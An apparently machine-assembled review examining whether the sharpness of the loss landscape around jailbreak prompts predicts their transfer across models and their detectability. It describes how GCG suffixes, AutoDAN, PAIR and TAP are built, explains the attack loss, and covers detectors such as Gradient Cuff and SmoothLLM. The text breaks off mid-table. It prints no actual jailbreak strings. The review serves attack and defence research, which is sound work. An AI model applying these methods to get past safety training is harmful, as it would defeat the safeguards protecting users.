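# Sharpness of the Loss Landscape Around Jailbreak Prompts, and What It Says About Transfer and Detection

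## Jailbreak prompts and the claim about their loss landscape

A jailbreak prompt is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play or an appeal to authority. Others are strings of near-gibberish that a program builds piece by piece. Safety training has not eliminated either kind. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes aligned models as still vulnerable and lists attacks of both kinds.

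One hypothesis is that a jailbreak prompt found by automated search works only in a small, steep region of the loss landscape, where a slight change to the prompt or the model makes it fail, while a prompt written in ordinary language works across a wide, gently sloping region. If that were right, the steepness around a prompt would predict whether it transfers to other models and whether a defender can expose it by changing a few characters.

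### Tokens, refusals and the number an attack lowers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. To generate an answer, it picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. Embeddings are continuous, which matters for geometry because a researcher with access to the model can change them by any amount, including to values that match no token, and observe how the output changes.

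Developers train the model to refuse after pretraining. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Developers can fine-tune the model on prompts paired with the answers they want. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Both methods shift the probabilities of different answers rather than installing a fixed rule, so the same model may reject a malicious query on one try and answer it on the next.

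*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) defines the refusal loss as the probability, when the model's answers are sampled at random, that it does not refuse a given prompt. The paper estimates this by sampling several answers and calculating the share without a refusal phrase. Despite its name, a refusal loss near 1 means that the model almost always complies.

Attackers usually work with a different number. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, fix a short compliant opening, a sentence in which the model agrees to help, and search for a prompt that makes this opening likely. If the opening consists of tokens y₁ to yₕ and the prompt is x, the attack loss is

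L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₕ | x, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁)].

A loss of 0 means that the model is certain to begin this way. At 0.69 the chance is one in two, and at 4.6 it is one in a hundred. The formula assumes that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to give the requested answer. However, a prompt can have a very low attack loss and still produce a useless answer. *SALSA* (2026), citing earlier work on generated suffixes, notes that forcing a fixed opening is an unreliable guide to real success.

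### Success, transfer and detection

Determining whether an attack succeeded therefore requires checking the answer. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, define a judge as a function that returns 1 for an objectionable response and 0 for any other, and the attack success rate as the average of its outputs over all attempts. Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases.

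The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends on the judge. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared judges against the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. The rule-based judge from Zou and colleagues' work agreed with the experts 80% of the time and called 23% of the failed attempts successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, called only 7% of the failed attempts successes but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Success rates from different judges are therefore hardly comparable. It also helps to measure a baseline without a jailbreak. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put 160 forbidden questions to Llama 3 this way, and its judge scored 39% of the attempts as successes.

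An attack transfers when it succeeds on a target model other than the one used to make it, which is called the source or surrogate. Transfer matters in practice because gradient search requires a model's parameters, which companies do not release for closed commercial systems. An attacker has to fit the prompt to an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from reusing one suffix on many requests to a single model, which is often also called transfer. The hypothesis concerns transfer between models.

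The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Hu and colleagues set their threshold using harmless queries from a public chat platform, so that the system refuses no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%. Detection by perturbation means altering the incoming prompt slightly and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Robey and colleagues change random characters in several copies of a prompt and follow the majority of the responses. Results for any of these defences also depend on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence.

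### How people and programs make jailbreaks

People wrote the first jailbreaks and shared them online. Many are templates, often a story or a persona for the model to adopt, into which a user can insert any request. Researchers who want a sample of human-written jailbreaks usually take the most popular templates from a sharing site.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou and colleagues, is the best-known automated jailbreak method. It leaves the request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that need not make sense to a reader. GCG uses the gradient of the attack loss, which gives the direction of steepest change, to find candidate token swaps, then keeps the swap that lowers the loss most.

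AutoDAN also searches, but over readable text. It starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and breeds variants of them in the manner of a genetic algorithm, favouring those that make a compliant opening more probable. (The name is ambiguous. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, use it for a gradient-based method that builds readable suffixes.)

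In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), by Chao and colleagues, a second language model proposes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a score, and revises the prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. Both methods need only the target's answers.

The hypothesis divides jailbreak prompts into two groups. An optimised prompt is found by a program that searches over tokens or pixels, usually with the model's gradients as a guide. A written prompt is in readable language and is composed by a person or another language model. GCG suffixes are clearly optimised, and human templates are clearly written. PAIR and TAP count as written, although they refine their prompts by trial and error, and AutoDAN fits partly in both groups. Chu and colleagues categorised these methods differently. They grouped GCG with PAIR and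 TAP, because all three revise a prompt in response to feedback, and placed AutoDAN in another group.

A GCG suffix differs from a human template in readability, the use of gradients and the amount of search behind it. If the suffix lies in a steeper region of the loss landscape, we can't tell from the comparison alone which of these differences is responsible. Selection may also affect the comparison. Chao and colleagues concede that picking the most successful human templates introduces strong selection bias, and a template may have become popular because it kept working as users reworded it and tried it on other models. Some of the robustness of human-written prompts could come from that filtering rather than from their being in English.

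### A valley in one dimension

In one dimension, the loss landscape is a curve showing how the attack loss changes as a prompt is altered little by little. A successful jailbreak lies near the bottom of a valley in this curve. The valley is sharp if the loss rises steeply on both sides, and flat if the prompt can change some way in either direction with little increase in loss. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) defines the terms in much the same way for training networks. The function varies slowly over a relatively large neighbourhood around a flat minimum, and rises rapidly within a small neighbourhood around a sharp one.

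A slightly different model might have a loss curve with the same shape that lies a little to the right. If we switch to that model and keep the prompt fixed, the loss hardly changes in the flat valley but rises much more in the sharp one.

A parabola makes this exact. Let the loss near the bottom be c + ½kx², where c is the lowest value and k the curvature, and let the second model's valley lie a distance d away. The prompt's loss rises by ½kd². If the model complies as long as the loss stays below some threshold T, the jailbreak survives when

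½kd² < T − c.

The margin, T − c, is how far the attack clears the boundary between refusal and compliance, measured in loss. With d = 0.1 and a margin of 0.3, a jailbreak in a flat valley with k = 2 survives because its loss rises by only 0.01, while one in a sharp valley with k = 200 fails because its loss rises by 1.0. Survival depends on the margin as well as the curvature, so the sharp prompt would also survive if its margin were 1.5.

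Real landscapes have thousands of dimensions and are less tidy. Keskar and colleagues found that even their sharp minima rose steeply in only a small share of directions, about 5% of the space, so the same point can look flat under a random nudge and sharp under a worst-case one. *Snare* (2026) traced suffix searches that kept changing direction across a rugged surface. Flatness would help an attacker only where the loss is also low. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows wide plateaus at the start of the search, where the program struggles to lower the loss at all.

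A claim about sharpness must also specify the loss and the kind of change being made. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) warns that different works define sharpness differently, and uses the curvature along the single steepest direction. Tokens are also discrete, so text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025), which studies ordinary prompts, measures sharpness over rewordings of similar meaning, while other work perturbs embeddings or swaps characters. A prompt may be flat under one kind of change and sharp under another.

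### Prompts as weights

An analogy with training makes the hypothesis plausible. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on training data, and the network is then tested on data it has not seen. Keskar and colleagues argued that networks in flat minima do better on that test, though others have since disputed this. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) extended the analogy to adversarial images, which are pictures altered so slightly that people do not notice but a classifier gets them wrong.

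| | Training a network | Making an attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | the weights | the image or prompt |
| What supplies the loss | training data | the source model |
| What provides the test | unseen data | target models |
| Success on the test | generalisation | transfer |

On this view, an attack that works only on its source model has overfitted to that model, and what helps networks generalise should also help attacks transfer. Lin, Song and their colleagues therefore applied a better optimiser and an equivalent of data augmentation to attacks. Looking for flat regions of the loss landscape is a natural next step.

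The analogy between training a network and optimizing a jailbreak prompt is imperfect. Networks train on thousands or millions of examples, whereas Zou and colleagues fitted a suffix to three models, and many attacks use only one. Training and test data also normally come from the same source, but two language models may differ in vocabulary, architecture and refusal training, so the target model's loss landscape is not guaranteed to be a slightly shifted copy of the source model's. If the target has no valley near the prompt, a wide valley on the source model does not help the prompt transfer.

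### Three claims

The closest published statement of the hypothesis is by Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, who report that optimised image jailbreaks tend to lie in high-sharpness regions and transfer poorly. They worked on models that take both images and text, and did not compare their images with written prompts. Taken in full, the hypothesis contains three claims:

1. Optimised prompts sit in sharper regions than written prompts.
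2. Flatter prompts transfer better to other models.
3. Sharper prompts are easier to detect by perturbation.

None of these claims follows from the others. Even if optimised prompts do sit in sharper regions, they could transfer just as well, since transfer also depends on the margin and on the distance d between the two models' valleys. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves an extreme case: when two networks give the same output for every input, attacks on the input transfer perfectly, even if the networks represent the input differently. Their loss landscapes over inputs are identical, so d is zero and sharpness doesn't affect transfer.

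Flatness might also help transfer among optimised suffixes, with flatter ones transferring more often than sharper ones, even if human-written templates are on average no flatter than either. Published assessments differ on whether optimised or written prompts transfer better. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR's prompts often transfer better than GCG's and attributed this to their readability, but an overview table in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) rates hand-crafted jailbreaks low on transfer and token-level ones moderate. Those ratings are summary labels and weak evidence, but they run against what claims 1 and 2 would together suggest.

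Jailbreaks have been called "brittle" in two senses. Zou and colleagues used the word for hand-made jailbreaks, which they noted slightly better alignment could often defeat. Robey and colleagues used it for machine-made suffixes, which fail when a few characters change. Both claims can be true, because the first is about changes to the model and the second is about changes to the prompt.

Detection also depends on the landscape around harmless prompts, which claims 1 and 2 do not cover. A detector can use steepness to identify jailbreaks only if harmless prompts are less steep. Hu and colleagues did find a steeper refusal-loss landscape around malicious queries than around harmless ones, but their malicious queries included prompts from PAIR and TAP as well as GCG suffixes. Their detector could therefore work even if optimised and written jailbreaks were equally steep. They also measured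 the refusal loss, whereas *FORCE* plots the attack loss. The attack loss can rise steeply while the refusal loss stays the same. If a small perturbation raises the attack loss from 0.01 to 0.5, the chance of one exact opening drops from 99% to 61%, but the model may still comply every time in other words.

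## Ways to measure how sharp a prompt's surroundings are

A claim about a prompt's sharpness has to specify the loss, the neighbourhood (the set of changed prompts that count as close), and the statistic that turns the losses in that neighbourhood into one number, such as the largest or average rise. Two papers that make different choices can rank the same prompts in opposite orders without either being wrong.

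### Worst case, average, slope and curvature

The definitions are simplest for embeddings, which can change by any amount. Let x be the full list of numbers in a prompt's embeddings, L(x) the chosen loss, and δ a shift of length ‖δ‖. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a shift of length ρ or less can cause:

S_max(x) = max L(x + δ) − L(x), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Average sharpness uses random shifts instead of the worst one:

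S_avg(x) = E[L(x + δ)] − L(x),

where E is the average over shifts whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define both quantities for a network's weights. Their versions also rescale each shift by the size of the weight it acts on, which the formulas here leave out.

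For very small shifts, both quantities reduce to derivatives of the loss. The gradient g lists the slope along each coordinate, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. Close to x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

A random shift is as likely as its opposite, so the slope term averages out and

S_avg ≈ ½σ² tr(H).

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Worst-case sharpness, S_max, at a small radius ρ measures curvature at a minimum and steepness everywhere else, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out. At a minimum the gradient g is zero, so S_max ≈ ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. On a slope the gradient dominates, so S_max ≈ ρ‖g‖.

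Most jailbreak prompts probably lie on slopes of the attack loss rather than at minima. A search over tokens can stop only at the embeddings of real tokens, and the lowest point of a valley in embedding space will rarely be one of them. A person writing a role-play is not minimising the attack loss at all. For text, worst-case sharpness measured over a small radius is therefore likely to reflect the gradient more than the curvature. Image pixels vary almost continuously, so an optimised image can come closer to a true minimum.

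Average and worst-case sharpness can differ greatly when the space has many dimensions. Suppose two prompts each sit at a minimum in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Around prompt A, the curvature is 200 in one direction and 0 in all the others. Around prompt B, it is 0.2 in every direction. Both traces equal 200, so random shifts of the same size raise the two losses by the same amount on average. But the worst shift of that size raises A's loss 1,000 times as much as B's. The sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues found are more like A, because they are steep in only a few directions.

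The trace is also less reliable away from a minimum. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) notes that it is a valid indicator of sharpness where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction. On a saddle, curvatures of 100 and −100 add up to zero, so a strongly curved surface can have the same trace as a flat one.

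### What the measurements cost

The gradient norm ‖g‖ needs the least compute of these measures, with one forward and one backward pass through the model. Average sharpness takes a forward pass for every random shift. Worst-case sharpness requires a search for the worst shift, usually by gradient ascent. For network weights, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 steps were typically enough, using an algorithm originally built to find adversarial images. A search can also miss the worst shift, which makes the prompt look flatter than it is.

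A 20-token suffix in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding has 81,920 coordinates, so its Hessian has about 6.7 billion entries. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) measures curvature without writing this matrix out. It computes the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector, which takes the same compute as one backward pass, and derives its curvature measures from such products.

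- To find the top eigenvalue they use power iteration. It multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, rescales the result and repeats, until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. Away from a minimum, that direction may be one in which the loss curves downwards.
- For the trace they use Hutchinson's method. It draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s and computes vᵀHv. The average of this number over many draws equals the trace, because the off-diagonal terms cancel.

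These methods describe the surface at a single point. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) also computes versions at a finite radius. It estimates the trace from the average rise in loss under random shifts. To estimate the top eigenvalue, it tries several directions, improves them by gradient ascent, and keeps the largest value.

All the gradient-based methods need the model's parameters and a loss with usable derivatives. The attack loss has usable derivatives, but the refusal loss comes from counting refusals among sampled answers, so a researcher has to estimate its slope by comparing counts at nearby points. Suppose the model complies 90% of the time and a small shift lowers this by 3.6 percentage points. Reducing the standard error at each point to 1 percentage point takes about 900 sampled answers, while ten answers leave an error of more than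 9 points. A larger shift needs fewer samples but gives a coarser picture of the landscape. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) explains that Gradient Cuff, the detector by Hu and colleagues, uses a slope of this kind.

### One curve, several rankings

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice of loss and statistic matters. Let t be a position along some line through embedding space, and let the probability that the model complies be

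p = sigmoid(4t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4t)).

This S-shaped curve rises from near 0 to near 1 and crosses 0.5 at t = 0. Here p stands in for the refusal loss. The curve's slope is 4p(1 − p) and its curvature is 16p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

If the loss is −log p instead, the size of its slope is 4(1 − p) and its curvature is 16p(1 − p). The attack loss would have the form −log p if complying meant producing one exact opening.

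| Compliance probability p | Slope of p | Curvature of p | Slope of −log p (size) | Curvature of −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 3.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | −1.15 | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Of the four prompts, the one at p = 0.5 has the steepest slope in p but zero curvature, so it ranks as the sharpest by gradient norm and the flattest by the Hessian of p. If the loss is −log p instead, the same prompt has the highest curvature. The prompt at p = 0.01, which almost always fails, is exactly as steep in p as the one at p = 0.99, but about 100 times as steep in −log p.

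The choice of radius can also change which prompt looks sharper. Moving back along the line by 0.1 lowers the compliance probability of the prompt that starts at 0.5 by 0.10, and that of the prompt that starts at 0.99 by only 0.005. Moving back by 2 lowers them by 0.50 and 0.96, respectively. The prompt at 0.99 looks 20 times as robust over the short distance and about half as robust over the long one, partly because its compliance probability has further to fall.

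All four prompts lie on the same curve and differ only in how far past the boundary they are. A jailbreak with a larger margin can therefore look flatter even when the landscape is the same. In a comparison of optimised and written prompts, one group might look flatter only because its prompts succeed more reliably. To avoid this, a researcher could compare prompts with equal compliance probabilities, or report how far each prompt has to move before the model refuses.

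Experiments on ordinary test questions show that the scoring rule can make a large difference in practice too. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to seven models in 12 differently worded templates. They scored multiple-choice answers in two ways, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options and by having a second language model judge the written answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with probability scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Human markers largely supported the judge's results, reaching the same verdict across all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions they checked, but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a harder science test.

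Reviews of earlier work describe greater sensitivity to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity in such reports to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording or format is unexpected. The attack loss is similarly rigid because it scores a single compliant opening, so some of its steepness may also come from the scoring.

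### Which prompts count as neighbours

Almost none of the points in a ball in embedding space correspond to text, because real prompts are isolated points. Sharpness over embeddings therefore mostly describes inputs that nobody could type. A defender who changes a character, or a user who rewords a sentence, jumps from one isolated point to another. The loss could rise steeply just around a prompt and still be low at every nearby piece of text, or it could change little just around the prompt and be high at all the nearby text.

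Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect the two kinds of space with the first-order part of the expansion above. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal states, called hidden states, for two prompts with the same meaning, and let y be the next token of interest. To first order,

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The gradient norm measures sharpness at the first prompt, and the distance measures how far the second prompt is from it. A small change in wording can have a large effect if either quantity is large. The inequality holds only where the linear approximation does, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that omitting the higher-order terms may introduce errors.

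One study tested 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the internal states of same-meaning prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, while the gradients became smaller. Two prompts can thus be close in one layer and far apart in another, so a definition of a neighbourhood based on internal states must specify the layer. Forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer reduced the model's sensitivity to wording, which supports the view that the distance helps cause that sensitivity.

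For text, the simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Robey and colleagues use it to define a k-unstable suffix, one that fails once at least k of its characters change. A suffix of 100 characters from an alphabet of 100 has 9,900 neighbours that differ in one character and about 49 million that differ in two. A researcher can test every single-character change but has to sample larger ones, which gives an average and may miss the worst case. Hamming distance can also exaggerate the effect of an insertion. Adding one letter at the front shifts every later character by one place, so the two strings may differ almost everywhere even though a reader would notice only a small slip.

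Token swaps define another neighbourhood, which GCG searches. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 neighbours one swap away, and testing each one takes a forward pass. A swap counts as one step whether the new token is a near-synonym or unrelated. Character and token distances can also differ, because changing one letter can split a word into different tokens.

Liu and Chu measured how far three such changes move the hidden states: typing errors in up to three words, formatting errors such as extra spaces, and synonyms substituted by a language model for up to three words. In Qwen1.5-4B, on open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest and synonyms least. A typing error changes fewer letters than a synonym does, so counting edited letters would rank these two changes in the opposite order. Liu and Chu attribute the result to tokenisation,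 because a typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

### Sharpness over paraphrases

Paraphrases make a more natural neighbourhood for a written prompt, since people reword prompts far more often than they scramble them. *Beyond Magic Words* defines sharpness over this neighbourhood and uses it to improve ordinary task prompts, such as instructions for counting objects. Its method, TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving), starts from a distance d between texts and collects every prompt q within a radius ρ of the prompt p:

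B(p, ρ) = {q : d(p, q) ≤ ρ}.

The sharpness-aware loss of a prompt p is the highest loss among prompts within a chosen distance of p. Subtracting the loss of p itself gives the textual counterpart of S_max. The distance could be the number of edits, the difference between paraphrase embeddings, or simply whether a prompt belongs to a family of rewordings of p.

TARE samples paraphrases of a prompt because nobody can list them all. A language model writes three variants, with instructions to keep the meaning, make only minor changes and look for versions that might perform worse. TARE tests the variants on a batch of three questions and picks the worst. In a separate call, a language model is given the original prompt, the worst variant and feedback on what went wrong, and proposes a revision. TARE adopts the revision only if the revision's worst variant does better than the old prompt's worst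 variant. A refined version, ATARE, also learns which parts of the prompt are fragile. In the counting task, it can rewrite the opening description of the assistant freely but makes only slight changes to the rule about the output format.

This is a rough estimate of the worst case. If one paraphrase in ten breaks a prompt, there is a 73% chance that none of three independent samples will break it. Asking for weak variants should improve the odds of finding one, but the result then also depends on how good the paraphrasing model is at finding them. The radius is vague too, because the instruction to make minor changes sets no numerical limit.

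The researchers compared the resulting prompts with those from TextGrad and Revolve, two methods that improve prompts using written feedback, on four reasoning tasks and five models. TARE and ATARE did at least as well in nearly every case, and sometimes much better. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, with GPT-4o as the helper model, Llama 3 8B answered 55.5% correctly with TextGrad's prompt, 57.5% with TARE's and 67.7% with ATARE's. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same model scored 81.8% with every method.

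These figures are accuracies, and the paper does not report the sharpness gap before and after. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the search for bad paraphrases, as expected if flatness helps. But that search also supplies examples of failure for the next revision, so better feedback could explain the gain without any change in flatness. Jailbreak research can use the study's definition of sharpness, but the study provides only indirect evidence that flatter prompts work better.

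### Moving the prompt and moving the model

Sharpness can also be measured by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model's weights, rather than changing the input as all the measures so far do. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Prompt Selection Improves Accuracy and Sample Efficiency*, call a prompt flat if its loss hardly changes when the weights θ shift slightly. Their basic measure is the gradient norm ‖∇_θ L(p, θ)‖, taken with respect to the weights instead of the embeddings. In practice, they add random noise to the weights five times and record how much the predictions change. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

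They used this measure to choose among 20 written instructions for each of six classification tasks, on four sizes of GPT-2. Flatness alone was a poor guide to accuracy, since a prompt that reliably gives wrong answers is also flat. When they added flatness to existing scores that approximate the loss, accuracy improved by 6% with one score and 9% with another.

Detection by perturbation changes the prompt, so it depends on sharpness in input space. Transfer involves a different model, and if the target is a slightly fine-tuned copy of the source, the two are a small step apart in weight space, so a measure like that of Shen and colleagues seems more relevant. If the target has a different architecture, no shift of the source's weights leads to it. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two spaces by shifting learned prompt vectors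 and weights together. Its measure is low only when the loss is flat in both spaces, but a high value doesn't show which one is steep.

A study from particle physics suggests that the two need not go together. Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, trained small networks to distinguish sprays of particles from a decaying Higgs boson from background sprays. Some networks had adversarial training, which shifts each training input in the direction that raises the loss and trains the network on the result. Others had sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which does the same with shifts of the weights. The researchers then estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue in each space, averaged over five runs. For the Higgs signal, with projected gradient descent as the adversarial method, they found:

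| Training method | Curvature over inputs | Curvature over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial training (shifts inputs) | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| SAM (shifts weights) | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Adversarial training made the loss landscape about 15 times flatter over inputs but more than twice as sharp over weights. SAM made it flatter over weights and left its sharpness over inputs almost unchanged. Both methods nevertheless helped the networks on data from a different simulator. For networks trained on Pythia and tested on Herwig, SAM closed 44% of the performance gap and adversarial training closed 46%. For networks trained on Herwig and tested on Pythia, SAM closed 20% and adversarial training closed 76%.

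To save computation, Rothen and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for only 5 of the 40 particles in each input and only the weights of the final layer. Adversarial training might have flattened earlier layers without the table showing it. But they also searched for the worst shift at larger radii, and there too each method reduced sharpness only in the space it had trained on, either inputs or weights.

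Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue for a closer link between the spaces. The two methods solve almost the same problem:

SAM: minimise over w the average of max L(w + ε; x, y), over weight shifts ε of limited size.

Adversarial training: minimise over w the average of max L(w; x + δ, y), over input shifts δ of limited size.

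A linear layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. Shifting the input by δ gives Wx + Wδ, and shifting the weights by Δ gives Wx + Δx. In both cases the later layers receive Wx plus a disturbance, so a network that becomes robust to one kind of disturbance may also become robust to the other.

For a single input x, flatness with respect to a layer's weights W implies flatness with respect to its input. The weight shift Δ = (Wδ)xᵀ/‖x‖² changes the layer's output exactly as the input shift δ does, and its size is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. If the loss stays low under every weight shift up to that size, it also stays low under δ. The converse can fail because matching a small weight shift may require a very large input shift or be impossible. The argument also covers only one layer. In a transformer, embeddings also travel along connections that bypass each layer, and shifting that layer's weights does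 not reproduce the input shift's effect along those connections.

The link may be real but weak. Zhang and colleagues analyse a toy classifier with one reliable feature, which no small input shift can reverse, and many weak ones, which favour the correct answer by an amount η. Adversarial training with shifts of size ε multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM multiplies it by roughly 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles this weight and SAM raises it by 0.7%.

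In their experiments, SAM helped more than one might expect from that calculation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, networks trained with SAM classified 25.4% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 11.4% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 3.4% for the Adam optimiser. Adversarial training reached more than 50%. Using SAM to fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model, on film-review classification also lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

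SAM could have made these networks more robust by moving images further from the decision boundary (widening the margin) without flattening the loss around them. That would reconcile the result with the eigenvalues Rothen and colleagues measured. Both studies also compare differently trained networks, whereas the hypothesis about jailbreaks is about different prompts on one fixed model. A direct test would be to rank a set of successful jailbreaks by their sharpness over embeddings and again by their sharpness over weights, and check whether the two rankings agree.

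## Sharpness and generalisation in trained networks

The idea that flat jailbreaks should transfer comes from research on trained networks, where flatness usually refers to weight space. A network may do worse on new data than on its training data, and the difference is its generalisation gap. Since the 1990s some researchers have argued that the gap is smaller for networks in flat minima. Others object that sharpness depends on how the weights happen to be scaled, and that the correlation fails in larger comparisons.

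### Arguments for flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, based their argument on how much information it takes to write a network down. For each weight they define a tolerance Δ, such that all the weights can move within their tolerances at once without raising the training error above an accepted level. Specifying the weights to this precision takes

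B = −(log₂ Δ₁ + log₂ Δ₂ + …) bits.

For 100 weights, B is 100 bits if each weight has a tolerance of 0.5, and 700 bits if each has a tolerance of 1/128. Under the minimum description length principle, the shorter description is better, on the view that a simpler network has less room to store the noise in its training data. *Flat Minima* (1997), the longer journal version, gives the argument a Bayesian form.

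Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of B. They tested it on a noisy two-class problem where a perfect method would misclassify 9.27% of the points. Ten conventionally trained networks exceeded that rate by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, while ten trained for flatness exceeded it by at most 0.25. The networks were tiny and were trained on 200 points. The algorithm also switched off unneeded units, so the gain may have come from the smaller network rather than from flatness.

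Keskar and colleagues brought the idea to modern deep learning. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small random batch of training examples, often 32 to 512. Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with much larger batches did worse on new data and ended in sharper minima. They attributed this to the noisier gradients of small batches, which can move the weights out of a sharp minimum. According to *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), this gap in performance seemed to remain even when training continued until the loss stopped improving.

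Later experiments challenged that explanation. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes researchers who attributed the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and eliminated it by adapting that number. Other researchers used suitable learning rates to train on batches of 8,192 images without losing accuracy. The training schedule may therefore affect both sharpness and test performance, in which case their correlation does not show that one causes the other.

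A more direct test is to train for flatness and see whether networks improve. Foret and colleagues did this in 2021 with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). From weights w with gradient g, SAM steps uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, which approximates the point of highest loss within radius ρ. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Each update takes two backward passes instead of one. SAM often improves accuracy on new data, and Andriushchenko and colleagues cite its success as one reason to take sharpness seriously. But SAM could work for some reason other than flatness, so its success is weaker evidence than a measured fall in sharpness would be.

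### The same network with a different sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that a network's sharpness can change while its behaviour stays the same. The argument uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For any positive a, relu(az) = a·relu(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by a and the next layer's by 1/a leaves every output unchanged, including those on test data.

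A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x), with one training example, x = 1, whose target is 1. For positive w₁, the squared-error loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. At these points, the second derivative of the loss is w₂² with respect to w₁ and w₁² with respect to w₂, and the mixed derivative is 1, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂².

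| Scaling factor a | w₁ | w₂ | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
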